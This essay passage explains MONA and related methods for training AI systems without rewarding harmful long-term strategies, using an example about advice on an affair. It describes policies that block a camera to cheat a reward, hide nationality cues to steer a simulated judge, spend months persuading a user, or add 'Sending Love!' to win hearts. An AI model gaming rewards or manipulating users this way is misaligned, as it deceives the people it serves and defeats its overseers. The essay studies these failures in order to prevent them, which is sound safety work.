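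The third task was a puzzle on a four-by-four grid. The policy earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, but a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The researchers wanted the policy to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from data that the DeepMind team had released. With ordinary training, the policy cheated this way 91.5% of the time and did what the researchers wanted 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did what they wanted 99.9% of the time. In a further test, a policy that had started out cheating every time stopped cheating after training with MONA.

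The approval in those runs was ideal because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already solved the puzzle properly. Nobody has such a policy for advice about an affair. In other runs of the same puzzle, with a simpler learning algorithm, the researchers added random errors to the approval. The policy then had to look further ahead to do the task well. Looking further ahead also made cheating more likely, although some settings worked even when the errors were large.

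### The price of relying on foresight

A policy trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. The researchers' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it a low score. Winning is exactly what the designers want in Go, so relying on the overseer's foresight would have weakened AlphaGo's play with no benefit in return.

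The loss isn't always that large. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval exactly matches how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the MONA policy will earn at least as much reward on average as the expert. It could also work much faster than any person. But on tasks where the measured reward is sound, ordinary training should usually do better. In 2025, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They argue for using it later because they predict that more capable models will find harmful strategies that nobody notices.

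### The affair under each method

Suppose the assistant can choose among three courses of action, and everyone agrees on how good each possible year would be. The overseer makes the same factual mistake as the woman, thinking the friendship is 80% likely to survive if she tells her friend at once, when the true chance is 40%. The numbers below are invented, except for 0.6 and −0.2, which follow from those chances.

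| What the assistant does | Overseer's forecast | True average value | Woman's average rating a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises her to tell him at once | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Advises her to let the partner confess first | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Advises her to tell him at once, then spends months persuading her that his anger proves she was right | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

A policy rewarded with the overseer's forecast learns to recommend telling him at once, and keeps recommending it no matter how many friendships end. A policy rewarded with the later rating learns the campaign of persuasion, which is worse. If the assistant had no chance to persuade her, the later ratings would train it to give the best advice, which the overseer had underrated.

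The better method therefore depends on how wrong the overseer is and how much the assistant can influence the person's later judgment. An assistant that talks to the woman once can do little to shape her view a year later, so learning from outcomes may be worth the risk. The risk is much greater if the assistant talks to her every day. This argument is based on incentives, since no one has tested either method this way.

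The overseer's 0.6 may come from the assistant's reassurance. MONA doesn't prevent this because the influence happens within a single step. Filan raised a related objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and an overseer imagines how the book will continue. She may approve of a future full of propaganda because it fools her, or because she expects the book to sell. Training would then reward a harmful long-term plan based only on what she imagined.

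Simulated hindsight is meant to stop the AI from being rewarded for such reassurance. Farquhar and colleagues would leave the problem to other methods, such as tools that help an overseer spot errors. They argue that these methods would be safer for future superhuman systems than showing the overseer simulated results, partly because approval based on such results brought the cheating back in a variation of the loan task. If the overseer and the woman shared a mistaken value judgment, neither foresight nor later ratings would correct it.

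### Between foresight and outcomes

An overseer can use different amounts of information about what follows an action. Farquhar and colleagues list six possibilities, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the affair.

| Source of the approval | What the overseer would do |
|---|---|
| Her own plan | Approve advice only if it would help her carry out her own plan for the year |
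| Her forecast | Read the advice and estimate how useful it will be |
| A better forecaster | Ask a research team or a prediction market |
| A simulation in which she takes over | Advise the woman herself for the rest of a simulated year, then score the result |
| A simulation in which the assistant continues | Let the assistant advise the woman throughout the simulated year, then score the result |
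| The real outcome | Wait a year and score what happened, as in ordinary training |

Most of this order is supported only by argument, but the researchers tested one of the simulated versions. In the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model finish each case from the policy's summary and used the resulting reward as the approval. The policy soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality. It could influence the copy even though the copy could not learn to cooperate. This supports the warning that simulated hindsight protects against manipulation only if the assistant's words can't influence the simulation.

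Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post that shares the title *MONA*, also rule out approval scores that a developer has worked out backwards from outcomes. In the comments, however, Shah recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, to catch simple mistakes such as clicking the wrong link. In the affair example, the overseer might see the woman's next message but nothing from the following year.

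### Outcomes that train the judge

Another compromise is to train a judge on outcomes and let only the judge reward the assistant. The developer would collect advice from past cases, train the judge to predict how each case turned out, and stop updating it before training the assistant. The assistant could not increase its reward by influencing a particular woman's year, since it would receive the reward before the year began.

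The AI could still learn to steer if the old cases contained successful steering. A judge trained on the third row of the affair table would learn that months of persuasion lead to high ratings, and would reward any message that looked like the start of that persuasion. A developer could reduce this risk by using cases where the advisers had nothing to gain from the later ratings.

*StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge on outcomes, using problems that have correct answers. The judge reads one step in a solution and explains whether it is sound. Each step's label is based on an estimate of how the solution turns out when a model continues from there, and the judge earns 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. For one model, 70.2% of the steps were labeled "correct", so a judge could do well by approving nearly everything. The researchers had to balance the correct and incorrect examples to make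 training stable. Advice about friendships could easily have the same problem, because most of it probably does no obvious harm.

Heath ran the most direct test of MONA with a learned judge, using the camera puzzle. One simple model predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the difference between the two predictions was the approval. In the best run, the policy never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

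This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, as Heath acknowledges, because a policy that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the policy might have learned the task or discovered how to cheat. Heath's judge also had to learn from examples of cheating, but MONA is meant to work even when nobody can recognise the cheating.

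In a much larger test at Meta, researchers gave a later outcome a smaller role, using it to choose an immediate signal for training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several signals to find one that predicted whether new users of the company's chatbot would still be active 8 to 14 days after they started. They chose the heart emoji. If a user's share of answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds of being active later were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up ratings. The researchers then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and used it alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

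Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, so it was a good predictor for models that had not trained on it. Training on its scores raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% with a small weight and 28% with a larger one, in tests with at least a million prompts for each version. The chatbot's tone also became more bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use the heart to close a conversation warmly, so these endings prompted the reaction without improving the answers.

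The extra hearts don't show that more people came back. Users who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to send hearts and to return, in which case prompting more hearts wouldn't bring more people back. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as continued use are much harder to predict from individual answers. Someone may also return to a chatbot every day because its moral advice is flattering.

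### Outcomes that only check the judge

A developer can also keep outcomes out of training and use them to detect when the judge has become unreliable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes such a check for questions with known answers. A fairly weak model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged a stronger model's answers, and its verdicts supplied the reward. The researchers used the correct answers to measure the judge's accuracy and counted a drop during training as reward hacking. Having two copies of the stronger model argue against each other in front of the judge reduced reward hacking.

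For the affair, a developer could ask the judge to predict whether each friendship would survive and compare its predictions with reports a year later. If the judge predicted that 80% would survive and only 40% did, the developer could correct it before the next round of training. This check would also influence the assistant somewhat, because the developer will keep the versions that pass. But choosing the best of ten versions conveys at most 3.3 bits of information about the outcomes (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3), while a yes-or-no reward for each of 10,000 conversations could convey up to 10,000 bits. The assistant would therefore have much less information from which to learn how to influence the results.

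The check would still mislead the developer if the assistant had influenced the people who report back. Suppose the judge predicts that women will regret a choice, but the assistant has persuaded them that it went well. The judge will look too pessimistic, and correcting it would make it approve of the persuasion. The developer would do better to check the judge against advice from people who never used the assistant, and also ask their friends.
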